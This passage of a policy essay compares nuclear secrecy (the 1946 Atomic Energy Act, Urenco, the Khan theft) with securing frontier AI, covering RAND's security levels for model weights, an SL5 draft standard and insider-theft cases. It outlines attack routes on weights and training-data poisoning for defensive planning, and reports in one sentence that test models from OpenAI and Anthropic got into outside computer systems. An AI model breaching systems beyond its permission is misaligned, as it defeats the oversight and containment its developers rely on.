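The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb in August 1949. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) argues that the Soviets could not have built theirs so quickly if the United States had not rushed to build one first. On that view, a national or joint project that speeds up a dangerous technology also gives rivals something to steal.

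### How a secrecy law closed the joint path

The wartime agreements barely covered peacetime. The Quebec Agreement dealt with finishing the bomb and let the American president decide what commercial benefit Britain would get afterwards. In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill went further in a private memorandum, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944). They agreed that "full collaboration" for military and commercial purposes should continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments chose to end it. Roosevelt died and Churchill left office within a year.

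The partnership was in trouble before Congress passed any law. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, by Arneson, the State Department's special assistant for atomic energy, describes the quarrel. In November 1945, President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation". When officials tried to turn the memorandum into an agreement, the Americans realised they might have to register it with the United Nations under Article 102 of the UN Charter. They feared the publicity would damage UN talks on the international control of atomic energy.

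Britain then announced that it would build large reactors to produce plutonium. American officials doubted that they should help put them in a country so exposed to attack. In April 1946, the British suggested avoiding a new agreement by recording the terms in the committee's minutes. The Americans replied that they would have to report the minutes too, and the talks ended. Truman later told Prime Minister Clement Attlee that he had understood "full and effective cooperation" to mean basic science, not designs for a plutonium plant.

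Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. Four provisions in the text, available as Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946), turned this quarrel into a legal barrier:

1. *Restricted data* meant all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or generating power from it. The only exceptions were data that the new Atomic Energy Commission decided were safe to publish. A discovery in these fields was therefore secret from the start, without any official having to classify it.
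2. The United States could not exchange information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed.
3. Anyone who disclosed restricted data to help "any foreign nation" could go to prison for 20 years. The death penalty was possible if the person meant to injure the United States. The law made no distinction between helping Britain and helping the Soviet Union.
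4. The Act would give way to an international agreement only if it was a treaty approved by the Senate or an agreement "hereafter approved by the Congress".

The last provision shut Britain out. The Quebec Agreement and the 1944 and 1945 memoranda were promises by presidents, and Congress had approved none of them. According to the encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the law's sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, told Churchill in 1952 that the Senate had not seen the Quebec Agreement. The two leaders had kept their partnership so secret that legislators ended it without knowing what the two had agreed.

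A new treaty would have overridden the Act, so the path was not closed for good. But officials who had failed to agree among themselves in April now needed Congress as well. They reopened the exchange in stages:

| Date | Step | What Britain could receive |
|---|---|---|
| January 1948 | Informal agreement (the *Modus Vivendi*) | Information in nine areas, as far as US law allowed |
| October 1951 | Amendment to the Act | Data on reactors and bomb material, case by case; nothing on weapon design |
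| June 1955 | Agreement on atomic information for defence | Information for mutual defence |
| July 1958 | Second amendment and Mutual Defence Agreement | Classified information on making and using nuclear weapons |
| May 1959 | Addition to the 1958 agreement | Components bought from the United States |

The Americans resumed negotiations in 1947 because they needed uranium. Under an arrangement made the year before, Britain was receiving half of all new ore. Arneson reports that stocks were piling up there while the American programme ran short. Under the 1948 agreement, the United States got most of the available ore, and the Quebec Agreement lapsed, including Britain's right to be consulted before the United States used the bomb. In return, Britain got only the nine areas of information despite its strong bargaining position, partly because the American negotiators could not legally offer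 much more.

Fuchs's confession in January 1950 ruined another attempt at closer cooperation. Congress remained cautious in its 1951 amendment, *Public Law 235*. Before sharing anything, the Atomic Energy Commission had to agree unanimously that doing so would substantially promote American security and that the other country's own security was good enough. The president then had to make a written finding based on advice from the National Security Council, and a congressional committee had to receive 30 days' notice while Congress was in session.

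Britain meanwhile built its own bomb and tested it off the coast of Australia in October 1952. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design. The American law could keep new information from Britain, but Penney and his colleagues could still use what they already knew. The law did force Britain to work out for itself how to run plutonium plants, which its scientists had seen little of during the war.

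Congress changed the law on 2 July 1958, according to the amendment history in CounselStack. The two governments signed their agreement the next day, and it took effect on 4 August, according to the UK government's *Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence Purposes* (1958). That was twelve years and three days after Truman signed the Act. The agreement is still in force, and IPFM's *US-UK Mutual Defense Agreement (2024)* (2024) has the text as last amended in July 2024.

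The 1958 amendment allowed the United States to share weapon designs only with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" on its own weapons. Britain qualified because it had tested a hydrogen bomb the year before. An ally that had waited for American help instead of developing its own weapons would not have qualified. If the United States applied the same rule to AI, its allies would have a good reason to build their own frontier models.

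Truman might have refused to share reactor designs even without the Act, since he was already refusing before it passed. The case is therefore weak evidence that a secrecy law can destroy a healthy partnership. It is much better evidence that such a law makes a damaged partnership hard to repair. The Act was a committing step because, once it passed, the president could no longer resume sharing just by changing his mind. It also did little about the most serious leak, since Fuchs had given the bomb's design to the Soviet Union before it passed.

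### Urenco's shared secrets

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast, so the heavier atoms move outwards and the lighter ones, which sustain a chain reaction, collect nearer the centre. Repeating this many times makes the uranium suitable for a power station, and many more repetitions make it suitable for a bomb. Governments that want to sell reactor fuel have to guard their centrifuges because another government could use the same machines to make material for a bomb.

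Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had each worked on centrifuges before they signed the Treaty of Almelo on 4 March 1970. The full text is in the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971). Each government, or a company it named, could take an equal share in the joint enterprises. A Joint Committee with one representative from each country supervised the enterprises and made every decision unanimously. The committee had to approve the location of major plants and any export of equipment or information to other countries.

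The partners also gave up the right to exploit centrifuges commercially outside the project. A government that wanted to start a new commercial research programme had to offer it to the joint enterprise first, and could go ahead alone only if the enterprise did not accept within four months. Even then, it had to offer the results to the enterprise before using them. These terms are milder than the ban on outside development in MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI, because a government could still pursue research that the enterprise had not accepted.

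Partners could not give notice to leave during the first ten years, and after that they had to give a year's notice. The treaty took effect on 19 July 1971, so no partner could leave before July 1982. A partner that left would still have to protect the secrets it had learned.

The treaty's annex on security answers several practical questions that the AI proposals leave open:

- **Grades of secrecy.** A table matched the countries' labels, so that a British "Secret" document was *Geheim* in Germany and the Netherlands. The receiving country could not lower the grade without the sender's consent.
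- **Minimum standards.** Each country protected shared secrets at least as strictly as its own secrets of the same grade, and never below a standard that all three had agreed.
- **Visitors.** An engineer's own government vouched for her in writing, stating how long she could have access and up to what grade. The host country's agency then told the site which subjects she could see.
- **Leaks.** A country that lost another's secrets had to tell it without delay. Only the country where the leak happened could prosecute, but the others could submit information and had a right to learn the outcome.

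These rules would let an engineer with a Canadian clearance enter a guarded laboratory in Germany if both governments had joined such an arrangement. They would also settle which country prosecutes someone who leaks secrets from a joint laboratory. They require only that each partner trust the others' checks, without a common police force or clearance.

The three governments were also right to agree on security rules at the start. On the day they signed the main treaty, they signed an interim agreement on security and classification, which protected the information they exchanged until the main treaty took effect. Roosevelt and Churchill had started sharing at once and left the peacetime rules for later. The three governments also published the treaty, even though the technology was secret. Anyone could buy the British edition for 25 pence, and the three parliaments knew what their governments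 had promised.

### Khan's theft and the sealed machines

None of this stopped Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who went to work in 1972 for an Amsterdam engineering firm that was a subcontractor to Urenco's Dutch partner. In 1974 the firm sent him to the plant at Almelo to help translate German documents on an advanced centrifuge. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with the designs and knowledge of which companies supplied the parts. Pakistan used both to enrich uranium for its bomb, and Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

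Khan was able to steal a German design in the Netherlands because of joint ownership. Even if the German government had guarded the documents perfectly at home, it could still have lost them through a Dutch firm's carelessness. The security annex has careful rules for government agencies and official visitors, but it does not mention subcontractors. Under the annex, the Germans and British could not prosecute Khan themselves. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence of attempted espionage in 1983, but another court overturned the verdict two years later because the summons had not been properly served.

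The theft can't be blamed on joint ownership alone, since a purely Dutch project could have hired the same subcontractor. The partnership survived the theft, which became public in 1979. That autumn the Joint Committee asked its working group on security and classification to study revisions to the rules. The group met on 15 and 16 October and sent a report to all three countries, according to a German letter described in NonPro Archive's *Pages 165-171 from FCO 96/1077* (2023). Urenco's owners had a standing body in which to argue about security, whereas Britain had to wait for Congress after Fuchs confessed.

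Urenco later expanded without giving new partners the same access as the founders. The 1992 Treaty of Washington set terms for a joint venture in the United States that would use the European process (the preamble is in umweltFAIRaendern's *URENCO Vertrag von Washington*, 2012). A 2005 treaty, published by the UK government, let the French company Areva use Urenco's process. Laka Foundation's *Treaty of Paris (2011)* (2011) records a further agreement on centrifuge plants in the United States.

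In practice, a specialist company made the centrifuges and supplied them to customers as "black boxes". The plant's operators could feed in uranium gas and collect the enriched product without learning how to build the machines. Even the United States, which has had nuclear weapons since 1945, accepted centrifuges on these terms.

Renting an AI model over the internet is much the same, because the customer never sees the weights. But the supplier can cut off a rented model at once, whereas Areva could keep enriching uranium in plants on French soil even if it fell out with its partners. The supplier could put a copy of the model in the customer's own data centre, but that copy would need much better protection than a centrifuge, because anyone who extracted the weights would already have a working model. Someone who opens a centrifuge still has to master its materials and make thousands more.

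### How far the comparison reaches

Nuclear comparisons have become common in AI policy. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Rebecca Gibbons (2026) quotes him in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, a critique of such analogies, but she accepts part of the comparison. She thinks it is reasonable to worry in both cases about how much depends on one person, because an American president can order a nuclear launch alone and the head of an AI company can make a decision that eventually harms millions.

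But a nuclear weapon kills people when a government launches it, whereas an AI model usually does harm when someone outside the company misuses it, for example to attack a power grid. Gibbons cites two experts who argue that nothing in the nuclear world resembles releasing such a general and adaptable capability to the public. The Anglo-American case is a poor guide to this problem because Groves never had to decide whether the public should have access to the bomb, while any AI project that sells its models has to decide what customers may do with them.

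Ownership is also different. The US government began the bomb project and ran it. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls the two undertakings "polar opposites" for that reason alone. In 1946, the president could transfer the laboratories, materials and patents to the new Commission because the government already owned them. The government does not own today's frontier models. A law that made AI research secret from the start would apply to private companies with foreign staff, foreign shareholders and customers in most countries. The companies would fight it in court, and some of their researchers would probably leave.

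Urenco is somewhat closer to AI in this respect, since it sells a service and the treaty allowed companies to hold the governments' shares. But its centrifuges were developed largely in state programmes, and the three governments mostly controlled the commercial rights they signed away. A government that wanted to bring OpenAI or Google DeepMind into a joint project would have to buy the company's consent or compel it to join.

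Stolen weights are also useful much sooner than stolen centrifuge designs. Khan needed years, a large budget and a network of suppliers before Pakistan could enrich enough uranium for a bomb, which gave other governments time to notice and respond. A thief with enough chips could use stolen weights the same day. Urenco survived Khan's theft, but a joint AI project might not have the same chance to recover.

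Algorithmic insights are more like centrifuge designs than model weights are, because whoever steals a training method still needs engineers, data and a large computing cluster. The atomic cases are therefore a better guide to protecting research knowledge than to protecting weights. The 1946 Act is relevant here because a similar law on training methods could also cut off allied researchers, including those who had helped develop the methods.

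The last difference is how easily inspectors can account for what a project holds. The Treaty of Almelo relied on European and British systems that accounted for nuclear material. Inspectors can weigh uranium and compare the result with the records. A September 2026 analysis in Foreign Affairs, reported in Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, points out that governments can track such material far more easily than AI models, which people can copy, transfer and adapt. Nobody can tell from a model's original file whether it has been copied.

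Chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium. They are scarce and physical, and few companies can make them, so the Netherlands has a bargaining position like Britain's when it held surplus ore. Inspectors could count the chips in large data centres to learn who could train a frontier model. They still would not know who had a stolen copy of one, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

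## Protecting model weights from theft

A thief can use stolen weights immediately, so a laboratory's defences have to prevent the theft. Several later security plans take their terms from *Securing AI Model Weights*. For that report, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists.

### How thieves get to the weights

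RAND lists 38 attack vectors (ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights) in nine groups. Some are familiar, such as exploiting software flaws and using stolen passwords. Others work through people, such as a bribed engineer or a spy who applies for a job. Attackers can also tamper with equipment before a supplier delivers it, or pick up the faint signals that computers give off as they work. Physical attacks range from planting a small device in an office to a military takeover.

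Attackers often start with a system far removed from their target. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. The program's maker had released a fix more than two years earlier. Spending more on one defence doesn't make up for neglecting another. Even a perfect login system won't protect the weights if an engineer has left a second copy on a badly guarded machine.

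A thief can also imitate a model without copying its file, by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. RAND's experts agreed that they were very unsure how well this and other AI-specific attacks would work.

Weights are easier to guard than most of a laboratory's secrets, because a frontier model's file is terabytes in size and most staff need only the model's answers, not access to it. But RAND cites leaks of leading models from Meta and Mistral that neither company could undo.

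### Five classes of attacker and five security levels

RAND divides attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and defines a security level (SL) for each class as the protection needed against it. A laboratory at any level must also meet the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Login with more than a password; records of who opens sensitive files |
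| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights only on servers; encryption whenever they move; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal employees | A few central copies; software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hackers | A hardware limit on outgoing data; chips that keep the weights encrypted outside a protected area |
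| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone inside; very few trusted suppliers |

The same state can mount an attack at SL4 or SL5. The top cyber powers can run more than 100 standard operations a year, but they reserve their best people and tools for a handful of targets. A laboratory that is safe today could therefore become unsafe only because a foreign government decided to give AGI a higher priority.

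RAND's experts also scored how likely each class of attacker would be to succeed with each attack in a single operation. Eight of the 38 attacks are probably beyond criminals and insiders but feasible for states, so a company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defence against those eight. A low score can understate the risk from a state, because a state can keep trying. If a state mounts ten independent operations, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

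In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and that a laboratory would probably need help from the national security community to reach it. It gave no such warning about SL4, although an SL4 laboratory would need staff with experience of state hackers. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. The upper levels are therefore a compromise between conflicting opinions, and a laboratory that met every SL5 requirement could still lose its weights.

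### What an SL5 laboratory would look like

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out 43 controls, in ten families, for the top security level. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit organisation that works with security engineers from frontier laboratories. They assume an attacker with up to $1 billion, several years to work, and the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. The document is a first draft and covers only measures that take years to prepare. A complete standard would add most of the controls that high-security government systems already use.

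The laboratory's sensitive work would run on an *air-gapped* network, one with no connection to any outside network. Within it, the weights would stay in *weight enclaves*, smaller networks that run only tested and signed code. Researchers would therefore run most experiments elsewhere on the air-gapped network and exchange limited amounts of data with the enclaves.

Hardware at the enclave's boundary would also limit how fast data can leave, so a thief who defeated every other control would still need time. Thiergart and colleagues let each laboratory set the limit. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte. Over an ordinary data-centre link of 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy them in about 13 minutes. With a limit of one megabit per second, copying them would take 93 days, even if the thief used the whole allowance and nobody noticed. That limit would still let out about 20,000 words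 of plain text every second, which is plenty for a research team. However, a thief could also send out a 100-page description of a training method in two or three seconds, so the limit does very little to protect algorithmic insights.

RAND's experts disagreed strongly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful, with almost no drawbacks, while others thought they would severely hinder legitimate work without stopping thieves. Whether the limits are practical depends largely on how the models are used. A chatbot with millions of customers could not run on this network, because it has to be online and sends out far more text than a research team. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a laboratory that is close to automating its own AI research and gets most of its value from using its models internally.

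The draft would cause particular trouble for a joint project. Each enclave must fit inside one facility, and no network may link two enclaves directly, so staff would have to carry large amounts of data between sites on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. Intelsat for AGI, which would spread its computing power across the founding countries, might have to train each model in one country and use the other sites for separate work. That would give the host of the largest site more control than the members had intended.

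The building would resemble the rooms where American officials read the most secret intelligence. It would have no wireless devices, and no windows unless safety codes required them. Pairs of interlocking doors would stop anyone from following a colleague inside. Metal enclosures around the racks would cut escaping radio signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. Only the most thoroughly vetted staff could enter without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be present.

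The chips may be the hardest part to obtain. They would have to decrypt the weights only inside themselves, run only signed code, encrypt everything they send to one another, and detect physical tampering. They would also have to prove remotely which software they were running (*attestation*). Nvidia's Blackwell chips do some of this, but they depend partly on a separate processor for protection, and makers of commercial chips don't promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks.

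A laboratory can't add these features to a chip after buying it, so it has to persuade the manufacturer to include them during the chip's design. Shielding is also hard to add to a finished building. The Task Force therefore wants laboratories to start now so that they could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and switch it on within six months of deciding to.

An attacker might prefer to sabotage a model rather than steal it, for example by planting documents in its training data that make it misbehave later. Thiergart and colleagues propose quarantining all outside data until it has passed automated screening, with people reviewing anything suspicious. They admit that no existing detection method is good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

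### Nevo's national sprint

Sella Nevo, first author of RAND's study, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that companies will not spend enough on security by themselves. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that hides a back door in a company's AI system for use in wartime. The back door would not reduce the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little financial reason to look for it. A company that spent heavily on security would also fall behind competitors that did not.

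Nevo wants the White House to coordinate a government effort across several agencies:

- The National Security Agency (NSA) would help companies check their software for weaknesses.
- DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop ways to rewrite insecure software and prove mathematically that it behaves as intended.
- The government would share more of its own technology for protecting hardware from tampering, some of which it has kept to itself.
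- The NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every three months, using secret software flaws, physical break-ins and employees' credentials.
- The Defense or Energy Department would build a small, secure facility that runs models without doing the main training, then lead construction of full-scale SL5 data centres.

The full-scale centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners, much as it runs the national laboratories. They are the part of the sprint closest to a national AGI project, because a president who later wanted one would already have the facilities. Most of the other measures would help private companies as much as they would help a national project.

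Nevo presents the sprint as a way for the government to develop the tools without having to use all of them, so the effort need not slow AI development. That is true while the tools remain unused, but once a laboratory moved its researchers onto an isolated network, every experiment that needed the weights would have to wait for tested and signed code.

### Where the laboratories stand

Anthropic's view of isolated networks changed within six months, according to its Frontier Safety Roadmap. In May 2026 it doubted that they were feasible in the next one or two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By 19 October it had built a prototype of its main research workflows under extreme security, mostly to find out how much the security would reduce productivity. It had not put similar effort into physical security. It planned to run some models in isolated environments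 "in the near future", and had begun introducing some of the necessary controls into its working systems.

These are plans and prototypes. Anthropic hopes its current protections will stop most attempts to steal weights but says it cannot guarantee they will work against future attackers. Its deadline for a broad set of security improvements is 1 July 2027. But it thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as early as the beginning of 2027, which is the situation the Task Force designed SL5 for.

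Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly equal to SL4 for the whole industry at that point, but does not commit Anthropic to reaching that level if its competitors don't. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, identifies a more modest commitment that holds whatever competitors do. Anthropic will maintain at least its current access, security and misuse controls for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons.

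OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, as well as before release, once a model reaches a "Critical" level of dangerous capability. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might meet that threshold for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) said OpenAI was rewriting the framework. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company was tightening network access and permissions across its research systems.

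In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model got into outside computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several Claude models doing the same. These incidents made the developers' own agents a further reason to limit outgoing traffic tightly.

Outside experts have criticized the companies' commitments. When Nevo wrote, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, which would not protect the weights from crime syndicates or the company's own employees. Nevo also found no concrete security commitments from OpenAI for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism much more likely. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the rewritten rules, AI Lab Watch asked for at least a plan that would let OpenAI reach SL5 if it chose to.

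No laboratory is likely to have reached SL5 by late 2026, because commercial chips still lack some features that SL5 requires. How far each laboratory falls short is harder for outsiders to judge. Anthropic, for example, removes details of its current protections from its public roadmap to avoid helping attackers.

### The same data centre for a national and a joint project

Imagine an SL5 data centre in Texas. In one case, it belongs to a US national project. In the other, the nine founders of Intelsat for AGI own it together. Most of the engineering would be identical. Both projects would want narrow interfaces to the weights, a limit on outgoing data, chips that reveal tampering, shielded walls and a rule against working alone. These controls stop a thief regardless of who owns the building. The differences are mainly in who has authority over the controls:

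| | National project | Joint project |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the keys | Americans whom the project trusts | People appointed by several governments |
| Who inspects | A US agency | Inspectors from the founding countries |
| Whose intelligence service advises | The NSA and other US agencies | Several services that may distrust one another |
| Whose soil | American, with US forces as protectors | American, with US forces as protectors and possible attackers |

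Thiergart and colleagues suggest dividing a key between two employees so that neither can perform a sensitive operation alone. MacAskill's plan applies the same idea to governments by requiring six of the nine founders to act together. The plan's main weakness is that a model must be decrypted before it can run. SL5 chips would reduce this weakness because a government that seized the building would also have to break into the chips.

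Whoever approves code for the enclave could approve a program that sends the weights out, so the joint project would need several countries to sign off on that code too. The chips would also accept new internal software signed by their manufacturer. If the manufacturer were Nvidia, the US government might order it to sign a version that removed the protection.

**Inspection.** The draft standard lets a laboratory's own security chief certify the building, but questions whether such a certificate means much. A foreign partner would have more reason to question it. But an inspector without the highest level of vetting would need an escort at all times, and an American escort might show the inspector only what the Americans wanted to show. The joint project would therefore need a way to vet foreigners to that level. Thiergart and colleagues leave equivalent checks for non-US citizens as an open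 question. Urenco's rules on visitors offer a starting point.

Attestation could make inspection less dependent on escorts. The isolated network can include secure offices elsewhere, so Dutch officials in an office in The Hague could regularly request proof of which software the Texas chips were running.

For a national project, NSA-certified encryption devices would be an obvious choice for links between buildings. In a joint project, Germany might worry that the NSA could read the traffic. The draft already requires two devices from different suppliers, one after the other, to guard against a flaw in either. The project could use one American and one German device, so an eavesdropper would have to defeat both.

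Nevo's practice attacks would be harder to share. The NSA would hardly want to reveal the software flaws it keeps secret to eight other governments. If it tested the building alone, its partners could not be sure that it had reported every weakness it found.

RAND mostly assumes the thief is a foreign state, but it warns that laboratories will find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services have a record of using state power at home. An American military takeover is hardly a security problem for the national project, since the government already controls the weights, but it is one of the main dangers for the joint project. Moving the joint project's building to the Netherlands would only change which government could seize it most easily.

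If the founders took over a national data centre later, they could not change its location, but they could change who holds the keys or inspects it, provided the builders had left room for foreign staff and offices.

### Whether weight security helps governments reach an agreement

Governments would gain little from a pact on AI if model weights were easy to steal. Suppose the United States and China agreed not to train models above a certain size, but an American company already had a larger one. Chinese agents could copy it, and China would have a forbidden model without a training run for inspectors to detect. A third country that had not signed the pact could do the same. A front-runner who expected such theft would also be reluctant to pause, because the pause would give thieves time to catch up.

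Anthropic's policy makes an exception for developers that are all subject to a credible safety regime. They would not have to protect their weights from one another, only from the strongest attackers outside the regime. A pact that included both the United States and China could therefore make SL5 unnecessary, because the remaining attackers would be weaker. But a country planning to break the pact might well begin by secretly copying a rival's model. The exception makes most sense where members already have similar models and little to gain from stealing. Relying on it would be risky in a joint project with unequal partners.

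The opposing argument is that strong security also protects a lead, which makes it more tempting to use. If American laboratories were twelve months ahead of China in research but theft kept the real gap to two months, the United States couldn't expect to dominate China with so small a lead, so it would have a reason to negotiate. If SL5 ended the theft, the gap might grow to twelve months, and a president might prefer to press ahead and use the advantage. China might see this coming and try to sabotage the data centres before they are secure.

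The same numbers are also a reason to improve security. With a two-month lead, the United States could pause for only two months before China caught up, but with a twelve-month lead it could stop for half a year to fix a dangerous model and still be ahead. Better security makes it easier for the leader to pause, but the leader may not want to. Security is therefore most likely to help an agreement if rivals have some way to see how the leader uses the time.

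Anthropic's October prototype checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. The company built it to detect interference with its own systems, but inspectors could conceivably use a similar method to confirm that a data centre was running only a model that the parties had approved. They would also need to know that the data centre had no hidden chips doing other work, and the rival government would have to trust the hardware that produced the proof.

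## Vetting staff and restricting research knowledge

A limit on outgoing data can keep a terabyte of weights inside a building for months, but an engineer who understands a training method still knows it when she leaves. Some of the most valuable methods are short enough to explain in a phone call. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's five security levels from weights to this kind of knowledge.

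### How research knowledge leaks

Methods are worth stealing because they get more performance out of every chip. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. That is three halvings in two years, so a thief who stole two years' worth of methods could reach the same performance with an eighth of the computing power. Aschenbrenner estimates that stolen methods would help China as much as a cluster ten times larger, which corresponds to about 27 months of progress at that rate. The thief could also reuse the methods for every later model.

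The RAND study lists 44 ways to steal insights, most of which also work against weights. Six are new. In one, *elicitation*, a spy draws out secrets through apparently innocent conversation. Another is getting secrets from former employees, who may not realise that something they know is confidential. Twenty experts contributed to the study, and those at its workshop consistently ranked spying through people as the most serious threat.

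Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* describes a scenario that OpenAI uses to train its staff. A spy who often brings a child to a San Francisco playground befriends an employee and asks about work while their children play. Anthropic and Google have given their employees similar warnings, because encryption can't protect what an employee tells a spy.

### What the five levels ask of staff

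The main defence is to divide the research into compartments, as General Groves did in the Manhattan Project. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional Dr. Chen, who selects training data and needs to know how well another team's secret training recipe works with different kinds of data. The table shows the staff measures each level adds and how Dr. Chen would get her answer.

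| Level | What it adds for staff | How Dr. Chen gets her answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary login security | She opens the other team's files and reads the whole recipe |
| 2 | Security training; exit procedures; sharing only with people who need to know | Her manager asks the other team for a summary |
| 3 | Background screening; software that flags unusual behaviour; a secrecy agreement for each compartment | An authorised researcher writes a summary that leaves out the recipe, and the system logs the transfer |
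| 4 | Approval for foreign travel; disclosure of risky relationships; searches on leaving | Two people approve the summary, and her copy carries a hidden marker |
| 5 | Clearance from a single country; no remote work; perhaps housing on site | She doesn't know who is on the other team, so an administrator passes on her question and guards deliver the answer on a drive |

At level 4, the laboratory can also set *canary traps* by giving each group a slightly different version of a document, perhaps with one false setting in a training recipe. If that setting turns up at a competitor, the laboratory knows which group leaked it.

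Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the first two levels to cost little, the third to constrain work noticeably, and the top two to change how the whole organisation operates. They think protecting insights hurts productivity more than protecting weights does, because it means restricting everyday conversations and documents. The experts mostly agreed that the top levels would be expensive, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth it.

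Whether compartments help a laboratory stay ahead depends on how much is leaking. Suppose they slowed its research by a fifth, or 2.4 months of progress a year. The laboratory would still come out ahead if the compartments stopped leaks that had been saving its closest rival six months of work a year, but it would lose ground if those leaks had been saving the rival only one month. A laboratory rarely knows what its rivals have stolen, so its managers have to decide largely by guesswork.

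### Two insider cases

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took know-how for building AI supercomputers. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he began copying confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work as one machine. During that time he was in talks to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and in 2023 he founded his own. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors alleged that he had an intern use his Google badge while he was in China to make it look as if he was at the office.

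In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit. On 1 September, the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison for the trade-secret counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing and that the State Department has sanctioned his business network.

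Google hired Ding in 2019, so a background check then could not have found dealings that began in 2022. Google would have had a better chance of catching him by monitoring large uploads and comparing his badge records with his travel. The threat of prison was also fairly weak. The standard sentencing range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, by comparison, allowed 20 years for passing atomic secrets to any foreign nation.

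The second case is still an accusation. In October 2026, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing described in NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, he also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. His lawyer calls the allegations "wholly out of character" and notes that the charge is illegal recording, not theft of trade secrets or working for a foreign state.

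Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an AI assistant that can search all of a company's files may reveal a secret to an employee who isn't allowed to open the file containing it. A laboratory therefore has to apply compartments to its own AI systems as well as its staff.

NDTV cites five people familiar with OpenAI's practices who say that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. If so, this part of its security was closer to level 1 than to level 2. OpenAI says it invests heavily in protection against insiders and states. NDTV also reports that in August an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure.

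### Four ways to control who learns a secret

A company or government can restrict research knowledge in four main ways, which become steadily harsher and harder to undo.

| Measure | Who decides | Who is excluded | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer checks and monitoring | The company | People who fail the checks, whatever their nationality | The company changes its policy |
| Government-assisted vetting | The company, with information from the government | People the government warns about, perhaps without telling them why | Either side ends the arrangement |
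| Security clearances | The government | Nearly all non-citizens, and citizens who fail the investigation | The government drops the requirement or changes the eligibility rules |
| Classification of the research | The government | Everyone without both a clearance and a need to know | Officials declassify it, or Congress acts if a statute imposes the secrecy |

The last column describes only the formal steps. A company can restore a researcher's access in an afternoon, but she may already have taken a job in another country.

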